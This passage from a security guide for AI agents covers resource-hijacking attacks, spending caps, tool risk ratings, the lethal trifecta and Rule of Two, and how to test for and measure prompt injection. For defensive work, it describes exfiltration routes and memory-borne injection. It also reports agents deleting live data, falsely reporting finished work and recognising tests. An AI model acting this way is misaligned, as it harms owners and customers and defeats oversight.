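Across four models, attacks that had the agent use a resource for the attacker succeeded on average between 70.0% of the time (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 89.6% (GPT-5.5). When the attacker instead asked for the resource itself, or for control of it, success fell to between 3.4% and 7.6%, even though the target, the tools and the attacker's goal were the same. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, at 5.6% for obtaining a resource and 89.6% for having the agent use it. If an agent refuses to reveal an API key, an assessor shouldn't conclude that it also protects the services billed to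 that key.

In 83% of the failed attacks on Gemini, the model never used the resource. It raised a safety or permission concern in only 5%, compared with about half for GPT-5.5, so Gemini's lower rate doesn't mean it was more careful.

Changing the harness helped a little. The attack succeeded against the same DeepSeek model in 72.3% of cases on Codex, which the researchers ran with full access and without approval requests. They also tried the attack outside the simulation, on agents they had set up themselves. An agent on Moltbook used its paid model access to run an evaluation for a stranger, and one in a group on Lark, a workplace chat service, trained a model on its owner's graphics processor. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the attack would work, but they show that it can work on real services.

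The high rates warrant some caution. Without a defence, OpenClaw passed each request to the model word for word. The model may have had no reliable way to tell a stranger from the owner, and many of the requests would have been fine coming from the owner. A language model also judged the cases that fixed rules couldn't settle and rechecked only those it had first judged safe, which could have raised the rates. Each test allowed only one user message, so it didn't measure what an attacker could achieve over several messages or whether an agent would become suspicious later.

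### What ResGate checks

ResGate separates interpreting a request from authorising it, two tasks that an agent usually leaves to the model. A small language model reads the request and identifies the type of resource and what the requester wants to do with it, such as check its status or use it up. Ordinary code then looks up whether this requester may do that. The harness supplies the requester's identity, so a requester can't gain access merely by claiming to be authorised. If the small model's answer is unusable, the code refuses the request.

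ResGate reduced the attack success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%. Agents completed 89.3% of normal tasks with ResGate and 90.4% without it. The most effective of the three existing defences tested reduced the attack success rate to 55.1%, and agents using it completed 65.4% of normal tasks.

The comparison favors ResGate because every attacker was anonymous and could only check a resource's status, while every normal request came from an identity with permission to do anything. A rule that refused all anonymous requests would have stopped every attack in this test without blocking any normal task. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ResGate would handle a harder case, such as an employee who is allowed to use the graphics processors for work but asks the agent to train a model for a friend.

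The researchers counted how many requests ResGate would have refused in the 750 attacks that had already succeeded, but they didn't rerun the attacks with ResGate in place. ResGate reads only the first request, so it can't catch an instruction that arrives later in a web page or an email.

An owner who adapts ResGate should also check its categories. The benchmark counts graphics processors as "material" resources, but ResGate's instructions put them under "energy" and use "material" for money and physical goods. This made no difference in the test, where all six resource types had the same rules, but it could lead to wrong decisions if an owner sets different rules for different types.

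It would help the travel firm to tie each use of a costly resource to the person who asked for it. Its assistant could answer booking questions from anyone but accept long jobs, such as translations or data processing, only from staff who have signed in. A cap alone would limit the cost of these jobs without restricting who is authorised to request them.

### Caps by step, run, user and day

No single cap covers every way to run up a bill. The amounts below are examples for the travel firm's assistant. On an ordinary day, it does about 60 runs of 20 steps each and costs about $291 without caching.

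| Cap | Example | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A tool result may add at most 5,000 tokens | One enormous result | A long series of small ones |
| Run | 40 steps or $16, whichever comes first | A loop | Many separate runs |
| User | $20 a day for each outside sender | One person who starts many runs | Someone with many addresses |
| Day | $600 for the whole assistant | Everything the harness pays for | Servers that the agent has already started |

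The run needs both a step limit and a spending limit. If every result added the full 5,000 tokens, 40 steps would cost $23.50 instead of $15.70.

Now suppose someone sends the bookings address a thousand emails, and each one starts a normal 20-step run. No run reaches its cap, but together they cost $4,850. The cap for each sender would stop this after four emails. OWASP advises this kind of limit on how many requests one source can make in a given period. If the emails come from a thousand addresses, only the daily cap helps, by stopping the assistant after about 123 runs. The firm then loses $600 instead of $4,850.

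A daily cap limits the bill, but an attacker who uses it up puts the assistant out of action for the rest of the day, which may be what the attacker wanted. The firm can reduce the harm by splitting the budget, for example into $400 for staff and $200 for incoming mail, so that strangers can use up only the $200.

A spending cap has to stop the agent from spending more once it is reached. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens in one weekend. According to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), the agent's prepaid balance automatically refilled with another $1,000 whenever it ran out. An assessor who saw only the $1,000 figure in the settings could easily have mistaken this refill amount for a spending limit.

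The harness, rather than the prompt, should enforce the cap, and it has to check the budget before each call. If 30 runs check the day's balance at the same moment, each may find enough money left, and together they may overspend. To prevent this, the harness can set aside the most a call could cost before sending it, then release what the call didn't use.

Owners can't rely on their tools to limit usage or spending. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found a limit on size, growth, calls or spending in only 17, of which just one limited spending. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of a widely used MCP library, who replied that the application around the model is responsible for limiting what goes back into the prompt.

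Even a good usage cap doesn't stop an attack. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack still worked on most of the models under tight limits on tokens and tool calls, and used as much of the allowance as it could. The assessor should therefore treat the cap as the expected loss and ask whether the owner could bear that loss every day until somebody notices.

### What a sudden cutoff can break

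A cap that stops an attack can also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues built a set of caps that stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But one cap, a limit on consecutive tool calls, also interrupted all 60 of their long, legitimate workflows at the sixth step, when they needed 8 to 12 steps to finish. When that limit applied only if the prompt was also growing unusually fast, it interrupted none of these workflows, and the full set of caps still stopped every attack.

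A spending limit can also stop an agent when it has almost finished a task. With a fixed budget of 10 cents, agents completed 13 of 24 tasks, while a more flexible budget let them complete 22. In the nine tasks that only the flexible budget let them finish, the fixed limit stopped the agent after nine of ten stages, so the owner paid for almost all the work but got no finished result.

The flexible budget started at 10 cents and grew by up to 6 cents when ordinary code, rather than the model itself, confirmed that the agent had made progress. A fixed budget of 16 cents might have done just as well, so the benefit may not have come from checking progress.

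In the travel firm's case, a cutoff could leave a booking half changed as well as waste money. Suppose the assistant reaches its limit after moving a customer's flight but before moving the hotel. The customer now has a hotel room for the wrong week. If an employee restarts the job from the beginning, the assistant may move the flight again or pay a change fee twice.

The harness can avoid most of this with two limits. At the lower limit, say $12 of a $16 budget, it stops the assistant from starting anything new, lets it finish or reverse the change it is making, and saves a list of what it has done. At the upper limit, it stops the run even if work is unfinished and alerts a person. The assessor should test the cutoff halfway through a booking change, because searches change nothing and stopping one can't show whether the cutoff leaves a booking half-finished.

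### Finding a runaway run in bills and logs

Billing data is a slow way to detect misuse. A cloud provider's activity log shows a new server or a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). Automatic budget actions can also run hours late because they depend on updated spending figures. Wiggers describes a case in which attackers with stolen keys cost a three-person agency $14,000 in a single day. An alert on unusual activity could have arrived while the attack was still under way.

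The harness's own log shows the problem even sooner. Under the assumptions used earlier, the first step of a run costs 10 cents and the 200th costs more than $3, so a steady rise in input tokens is itself a warning sign. Other signs are the same call repeated with the same arguments, a string of failures, and more calls after the requested work is done. The travel firm's assistant normally makes about 1,200 calls a day. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case made more than 250 a minute, so even a simple alert on the call rate would have caught it almost immediately.

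Comparing the harness's log with the provider's usage record helps to identify the cause:

| Cause | Harness's log | Provider's record | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | Very long runs, or a great many runs | Matches the harness's log | Stop the runs and block their source |
| Hijacking | Runs of normal length, for a purpose that isn't the owner's | Matches, and the total may look ordinary | Find out who asked and who received the result |
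| Stolen key | No sign of the calls | Calls that the harness never made | Revoke the key |

Either a thief or the agent itself may have made calls that are missing from the harness's log. An agent that can run code may have found a key on the machine and used it directly, as PocketOS's agent did with a token for the company's hosting provider. Giving each agent its own key makes such calls easier to trace and lets the owner revoke one key without stopping everything else.

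Hijacking is the hardest of the three to spot because the usage figures look normal. Translating a novel might cost less than making a complicated group booking. To find hijacking, somebody has to read a sample of the runs and work out what each one was for, which is practical only if the log records who made each request.

Stopping the agent may not stop the spending, because the servers, scheduled jobs and subscriptions it has started keep running. After an agent has run out of control, the owner should list everything it created, using the cloud provider's activity log rather than the agent's own report, and shut down each item by hand.

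## Rating actions and finding dangerous combinations

The travel firm can't fix every weakness in its assistant at once, so it needs to decide which tools to deal with first. It can reasonably start by rating each tool separately, but an attacker usually has to combine two or more tools to cause the worst losses.

### Five ratings for each tool

At its workshop, NIST collected ways of sorting tools, including by severity, reversibility and ease of detection. NIST notes that a risk-based rating depends on how the owner deploys the tool, so no published score for "send mail" will suit every agent. The scale below is for a small firm and adds two criteria: how many people an action can affect, and who can write the text that the tool brings in.

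| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Under 100 euros or an hour's work | Up to 2,000 euros, a week's work or a leak inside the firm | More than that, or a leak outside the firm |
| Reversibility | The firm can undo it within a day | Partly, or with some loss | The firm can't undo it |
| Reach | Only the person using the assistant | Colleagues, or one outsider | Many outsiders |
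| Detection | Staff would notice during normal work | Somebody has to check a record | The firm may have no useful record |
| Exposure | No outsider can write what the tool returns | Outsiders can, after a step such as booking a trip | Any stranger can |

Severity counts repeated calls and ignores recovery, which has its own row. The company card gets a 3 because nothing caps its total spending.

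The assessor should rate what the login permits. OpenAI's guide for businesses, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The firm's customer lookup originally used a login that could rewrite every booking, so its severity rating would have been 3. The ratings below assume the firm has since given it a read-only login.

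| Tool | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Detection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Send mail | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Read shared drive | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Write to shared drive | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Look up customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Update customer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fetch web page | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pay by company card | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
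| Run code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Post in staff chat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The separate scores are more useful than a total. Sending mail, writing to the drive and updating a customer all get a 3 for severity, but the firm can restore the drive, can only partly restore the bookings and can't take back the mail, so it should deal with mail first. In a total, a good score on one criterion can also offset a bad one on another, even though low exposure doesn't make a fraudulent email easier to undo.

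The customer lookup has the lowest total of the ten. On these ratings, the firm would probably leave it until last.

### Why separate ratings miss the main danger

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a hotel that suits a customer. The assistant looks up the customer and then fetches several hotel pages, one of which contains injected instructions. The assistant follows the instructions, looks up more customers and puts their passport numbers in the URLs of further web requests.

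Each tool on its own gets a 1 for severity. The lookup shows customer records only to staff who are already allowed to see them, and the web fetch has nothing private to send. Together they get a 3 for each of severity, reversibility, reach and exposure, because a stranger's text can make the agent send thousands of customers' details out of the firm, and this can't be undone.

The separate ratings understate the risk because the tools share a prompt. "Send mail" gets a 1 for exposure because it returns nothing that an outsider wrote. But once the assistant has read a stranger's email, that text can influence every later call in the session, including one to send mail. In practice, every tool is as exposed as the most exposed tool used before it. A tool that can send data out can also send whatever the other tools have read.

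### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. He wrote mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers. A supplier can fix a data leak in its own product, but it can't protect a user who combines that product with someone else's.

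A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public reports written by strangers, open private code repositories and publish changes that outsiders could see. An assessor who looks only for suspicious pairs of tools would miss this. The travel firm's code tool has the same problem if its server can reach the internet.

Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. In June 2026, Willison therefore welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. The setting doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model or affecting its answers. Willison also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief.

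### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent have at most two of these properties within a session until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent needs supervision, either by a person's approval or by another reliable check.

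One of Meta's hypothetical examples resembles the travel firm's assistant. A public travel agent searches the web (A) and holds a user's private information (B), so its developers restrict C. A person must confirm every reservation or payment, and the agent can open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself.

### How the two rules differ

In logical form, the combinations that each rule warns against are:

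Trifecta: untrusted content AND private data AND external communication

Rule of Two: untrusted content AND (private data OR a sensitive system) AND (external communication OR a change of state)

Every session with the trifecta therefore has all three of Meta's properties, but a session can have Meta's three without the trifecta. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete bookings can do serious damage without sending anything out. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and praised Meta for adding state changes.

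Meta accepts all three properties under supervision, while Willison advises against the trifecta altogether. Meta also counts properties within a session, so owners can split a job into two sessions.

The next table applies both rules to pairs of the travel firm's tools, except the code tool, which breaches both rules by itself. The firm's mailbox, drive, customer database and card count as sensitive systems, and the staff chat is assumed not to load link previews.

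| Second tool | Together with the inbox, the shared drive or the customer lookup | Together with the web fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch web page | Breaches both | Same tool |
| Send mail | Breaches both | Breaches the Rule of Two |
| Pay by company card | Breaches both | Breaches the Rule of Two |
| Write to shared drive | Breaches the Rule of Two | Breaches the Rule of Two |
| Update customer | Breaches the Rule of Two | Breaches the Rule of Two |
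| Post in staff chat | Breaches the Rule of Two | Breaches neither |

Of the 36 pairs among the nine tools, 9 have all three parts of the trifecta and 22 break the Rule of Two. The payment card counts as a way to send data out because an order can include a name or a message to the seller.

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Taken literally, "change state" includes marking an email as read, so the inbox tool would breach the Rule of Two by itself. A sensible assessor would ignore such a small change, but should write down which kinds of changes they ignored. Otherwise the next assessor may get a different count from the same tools.

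### What changes when the firm removes or splits a permission

Suppose the assistant has three tools for rearranging a trip: it can look up the customer, fetch web pages and update the booking.

| Change | Trifecta | Rule of Two | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breached | Breached | Nothing |
| Remove the update tool | Breached | Breached | Automatic booking changes |
| Remove the web fetch | Avoided | Breached | Hotel research |
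| Remove the web fetch and hide text that customers wrote | Avoided | Avoided | Hotel research and customers' special requests |
| Research hotels in one session, then change the booking in another with customers' text hidden | Avoided | Avoided | Time spent copying the choice of hotel, and the special requests |

Removing the update tool doesn't fix either breach, even though that tool is the only one of the three that changes anything in the firm's systems. The lookup and the web fetch are enough for a leak. Removing the web fetch stops the leak, but a customer could still write a note that gets the assistant to change somebody else's booking. Hiding the notes prevents both, provided staff have checked the remaining fields, such as names.

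Splitting the job into two sessions keeps most of the assistant's usefulness, but it works only if an employee carries the choice of hotel from one session to the other. If the assistant passed along its own summary of the hotel pages, the second session would again contain text that strangers could have influenced.

Meta also allows an agent to change what it can access or do within a session. For example, it can use the internet first, then permanently disable communication before it opens internal systems. The travel firm's assistant could research hotels, disable communication, and then look up the customer. But the hotel pages would still be in the prompt, so the assistant must not update the booking in that session without approval.

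An owner may also think they have removed a property when they haven't. Claude's web fetch tool had a restriction much like the one in Meta's travel example, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this in 2026 to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, the agent could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those emails could load outside images when the user opened them, and the image requests could leak data. So for the travel firm, limiting "Send mail" to colleagues would remove the way out only if their mail program doesn't load outside images.

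### Harms outside both rules

Willison soon pointed out that Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two labelled the combination of untrusted inputs and changes of state "safe", although this pair can do harm even without private data. Making an exception for it would make the rule less simple. One of the rule's authors replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum bar.

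That answers the objection for the user but not for other people. The OpenClaw agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, so it arguably lacked property B and complied with the rule.

Several harms from earlier sections can also occur in an agent that satisfies both rules:

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion caused by injected text | Not covered | Covered if the data matters to the owner |
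| Deletion by mistake | Not covered | Not covered |
| A huge bill | Not covered | Covered only if injected text makes the agent use a sensitive paid service |
| A misleading answer | Not covered | Not covered |

PocketOS's agent, for example, was working on the company's own systems when it deleted the database. It had B and C, and the reported account mentions no text from outsiders, so the agent would have passed both tests. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that its rule doesn't solve, and says the rule supplements least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

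Meta also leaves out misinformation in an agent's response, which it considers a "lower consequence" result of injection. This is too optimistic when somebody acts on the response. If the finance assistant in SecureFlag's example only advised the manager, it would not have property C, but the manager could still pay the fraudulent invoice.

Checking each session separately can also miss a dangerous combination. Invicti notes that an injection saved to an agent's memory affects every later session that reads it. Suppose the travel firm's assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves a note. On Tuesday it starts a new session with access to customer records and outgoing mail, and reads the note. Each session appears to have only two of the three properties, but the note brings untrusted content into Tuesday's session, which then has all three. The assessor should count saved notes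 and files as untrusted if the agent wrote them after reading untrusted content.

The Rule of Two makes an exception for supervised agents, but supervision depends on people paying attention. Willison reports a test in which Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a session where one approval request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers may be less careful than people working with their own data, but the result is still poor support for treating a click on "approve" as a reliable check. Anthropic calculated that the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

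Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and its employee Thariq Shihipar suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". In a commissioned test, no injection attempt had succeeded against Anthropic's recent models in that mode. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such check could recognise a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. If automatic checks hold up, breaking either rule will be less likely to cause a loss, but the possible loss will be just as large.

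### How likely is an attack?

The ratings so far describe what could happen. To decide what to fix first, the firm also needs to know roughly how often it happens, and the evidence on this is contested.

For its 2026 list of risks in language-model applications, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with incident records for the first time. The security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. OWASP based three quarters of each entry's final weight on the vote and one quarter on the incidents, because it didn't want a single unusual year of data to override its experts.

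Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, ranked high on both measures and rose from sixth to third. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. Invicti agrees, although it also describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which votes and incidents match fully.

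OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, an owner who relaxed these defences would see more incidents.

The opposing reading is that injection rarely does serious harm because few criminals have found it worthwhile. In the large web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, only 13 of more than 15,000 injections aimed to extract data, which fits this reading. The deletions and runaway bills in earlier sections also fit, since most involved no attacker.

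A low count is consistent with both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them. Records of blocked attacks would help, as would comparing companies with strong and weak defences. Defences plausibly explain the low count for large suppliers, which have fixed many leaks that researchers reported before anyone was known to have used them. They are a weaker explanation for small firms that connect an agent to their mail with few safeguards. If criminals often attacked such firms successfully, more cases would probably have surfaced, unless the victims hadn't noticed.

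They may well not have noticed. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, the agent's answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. Incident records have other biases too:

- Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products, often found by researchers before any harm occurs. An owner who gives an agent too many permissions may never appear in one.
- Databases of AI harms depend on cases becoming public. A customer can post a screenshot of a chatbot's false answer, but a company has good reason to keep a theft quiet.
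- An incident can fit several entries. EchoLeak began with injection and ended with disclosure, so a classifier that picks one label will undercount the other.
- About 14% of OWASP's incidents lacked enough detail to classify, and they may differ from the rest.
- A count gives a wrong hotel price the same weight as a deleted database, and doesn't show how many agents were running without trouble.

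The vote has its own bias. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that it measures what practitioners worry about and work on rather than the harm seen in incidents. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, questions the high rank of excessive agency because an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but it doesn't justify letting a booking assistant spend 2,000 euros at a time.

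An owner's own clean record is also weak evidence. A warning that Willison quotes is that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". An attacker who can email the assistant can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 300 has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores an email once will probably ignore an identical one, and an attacker who sees the results can improve the next attempt. The calculation still shows why the exposure rating matters, because anyone can send the firm 300 emails, but few people would book 300 trips to fill in the notes field.

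The travel firm can make its first changes without settling the dispute over OWASP's figures. A read-only login for the lookup tool and a daily limit on the card protect against both mistakes and attackers. Separating hotel research from customer records protects mainly against injection, though it also stops the assistant from accidentally including a customer's name in a search. The firm should make that change too, because 20,000 customers' details are at risk and staff would have only a little copying to do.

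## Testing what the agent can be made to do

The travel firm has given the customer lookup a read-only login and put a daily limit on the company card. It now needs to know whether these limits hold, and how often a stranger's text can get the assistant to do harm within them. A limit in ordinary code gives the same result every time, so a tester can check the card limit by sending a payment request above it, without involving the model. But a model may ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so testing the model takes many attempts.

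### Setting up an authorised test

Before the test starts, the owner should agree in writing what the tester may attack, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The owner can't give permission on behalf of other companies. The assistant depends on an outside mail service, public websites and a model provider, so the tester has to follow those companies' rules or replace their services with stand-ins.

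The tester works on an isolated copy of the assistant with the same model, prompt, tools and permissions, but with made-up customers, a test mailbox and a card that can't spend real money. The network should block all outbound traffic from the copy except to the model's provider. The tester should also replace every stored password, because PocketOS's agent, while working in a staging environment, used a stray token to delete live data.

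*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses only stand-in tools. These record which tool the model chose, the arguments, any decision by a defence and the final action, but change nothing on a real network. Stand-ins make it easy to repeat a test hundreds of times, but they can't show whether the real database would have rejected a call. The firm could use stand-ins for most attempts and run a smaller number on the real software with fake data.

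Testers who can read the agent's code need one more rule, which *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies to authorised audits. They may search the code for weak points, but an attack counts only if it goes through a channel an attacker could use, such as an uploaded file or a retrieved document. Otherwise a tester could "succeed" by editing the travel firm's database directly, which an outsider cannot do.

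### Stating the forbidden outcomes

The tester should write down beforehand exactly what would count as a failure. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague, because people may disagree afterwards about whether it happened. "A particular made-up passport number has left the test system" is precise enough for a program to check.

| Category | Example of a forbidden outcome | Where the tester looks |
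|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A note written by one customer changes another customer's booking | The database before and after the run |
| Data access | A made-up passport number leaves the test system | Network records, sent mail, files that outsiders can read |
| Responses | The assistant recommends an invented hotel that only planted pages praise | The saved answer |
| Resource cost | A stranger's email starts a translation job, or a single run costs more than $16 | The harness's log and the provider's usage record |

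The firm would need several outcomes for tool calls, covering at least email, payments and deletions. Each fake record should contain a unique value so the tester can tell which record leaked.

The test also needs ordinary jobs that the agent should complete, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. *NetInjectBench* includes ten scenarios in which the agent has approval to make a change.

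### Judging success from recorded effects

The agent's own account is poor evidence, as the hidden leaks in *Silent Egress* and the false reports of completed reviews showed.

InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, ignored what the agent said when scoring attacks. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses the same rule: an attack succeeds only if the attacker's target text appears in the arguments of a real tool call. This measures what the model tried to do, so it would count an email that the mail server then rejected. A tester who wants to measure actual damage also has to check whether the email arrived.

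Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise testers never to let the system under test grade itself. They prefer fixed checks, such as comparing files before and after a run or reading network records. Some outcomes, such as a misleading answer, may need a model as judge. For these, they recommend using an independent judge and having people review 10% to 20% of the verdicts.

Researchers don't always keep these roles apart. In one of the two sets of tests in *AutoPI* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B was the model under attack, the judge, the tool simulator and the attack generator. A judge may miss the same things as the model it judges, especially if they are the same model.

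Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise resetting the system between attempts. For the travel firm, this includes deleting any notes the assistant has saved, because a note left by one attack could cause the next one to succeed.

The copy should look realistic, because models can often recognise a test. For example, a fake customer should have an ordinary name and not "Test Customer 12". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These were general audits of behaviour rather than injection tests, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

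### What to measure

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the attack success rate with two measures of usefulness. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and benign utility is the share of tasks it completes without an attack.

Suppose the tester attacks the travel firm's assistant in 100 runs:

| | User's task completed | User's task not completed |
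|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 6 | 2 |
| Attack failed | 70 | 22 |

The attack success rate is 8% and utility under attack is 76%, but the 76% includes six runs in which the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's. It did only the user's task in 70 runs. The 22 runs in the bottom right corner, where it did neither, also matter, because if an agent stops whenever it sees suspicious text, anyone who can put such text in front of it can interrupt its work.

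Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several other measures, three of which are especially useful for outbound actions.

The **unsafe action rate** is the share of all test scenarios, including harmless ones, in which the agent takes a forbidden action. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes the agent's own mistakes. But it also depends on the mix of scenarios. If an agent breaks a rule in 8 of 100 attack scenarios and 2 of 100 ordinary ones, its unsafe action rate is 5%. If the tester adds 200 ordinary scenarios and the agent fails 4 of them, the rate falls to 3.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. The tester should also report the rate for each group separately.

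**Cost-exploit susceptibility** is the average amount an attacker can make the agent spend in a fixed period. Suppose a tester tries to run up the assistant's bill in ten one-hour sessions. If eight sessions cost $4 each and two cost $180 each, the average is $39.20 an hour. An average doesn't show how expensive the two worst sessions were, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun also ask for the worst case.

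**Time to contain** runs from the start of an incident until somebody or something stops it. A tester can measure it with a drill, such as a harmless endless loop. If the loop starts at 10:00, an alert arrives at 10:06 and an employee stops the agent at 10:20, the time to contain is 20 minutes. At the rate in the accounting case from Mandiant, more than $800 a minute, that loop would have cost over $16,000. The firm should repeat the drill when the response is likely to be slow, such as on a Saturday night, because the slowest response will probably cause the largest loss.

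Models and prompts change often, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend repeating the tests with every update. They suggest, for example, making 100 attempts for each type of attack and blocking an update if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points. But 100 attempts are too few to reliably detect a two-point rise. An agent with a true rate of 10% could easily score 7% in one round and 13% in the next. The firm would need far more attempts, or a looser rule, to distinguish a worse update from chance variation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do ask for confidence intervals, which would show that the measured rates are too uncertain for this rule.

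### Public benchmarks since 2024

A small firm can't run thousands of attacks on every model it considers, so it will probably look at public benchmarks first. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, are among the best known. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four groups. The agent works through several steps with simulated tools, and a program then checks whether the simulated environment changed as the attacker wanted. According to *AutoPI*, most published defences have been tested on AgentDojo.

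*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) takes a narrower approach. Its b3 benchmark, released in October 2025, freezes an agent at the moment of an attack and tests a single call to the model. The researchers, mostly from the security company Lakera, collected 194,331 different attacks through an online game and used the collection to compare 34 models. The benchmark has ten situations, each in three versions: one with few security instructions, one with stricter instructions and more harmless data, and one with a model acting as an extra judge. Models that reasoned before answering were more secure, but larger models were no more secure than small ones.

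Testing one call at a time makes models easier to compare because the rest of the agent stays the same. But it leaves out controls in the harness, such as a rule against paying unknown accounts. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that these parts are crucial to a real agent's security.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition in which attackers also had to hide the agent's actions from its user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, and succeeded at least once against every model.

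In August 2026, the company Alice published a test of agents doing office work, covering eight models and 147 attack scenarios from seven industries. Cohen and Segal (2026) report in *ENT-IPI Bench* that every frontier model failed in most of the scenarios.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables, which means changing one thing at a time. If a tester changes the model and the tools together, a lower success rate could be due to either.

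### Results from the model developers

Developers publish their own injection results, often in a system card, which describes how they tested a model before release. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection but 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect score matters more for an agent that reads strangers' mail. If these scores are the percentage of attacks resisted, indirect attacks worked 2.87% of the time, 287 times as often as direct ones.

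Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Against attacks on agents more generally, it performed about as well as the earlier models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. One of Anthropic's system cards has separate sections for external testers, attackers who adapt to the model, and a live bug bounty. This separation is helpful because an agent that resists known attacks can still fail against a person who keeps trying.

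Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes measurement and monitoring tools that the company uses alongside its defences. PromptArmor, an outside company, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent Google model. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a reason to emphasise successful attacks.

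These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. An owner should check which model the agent uses before relying on a system card.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

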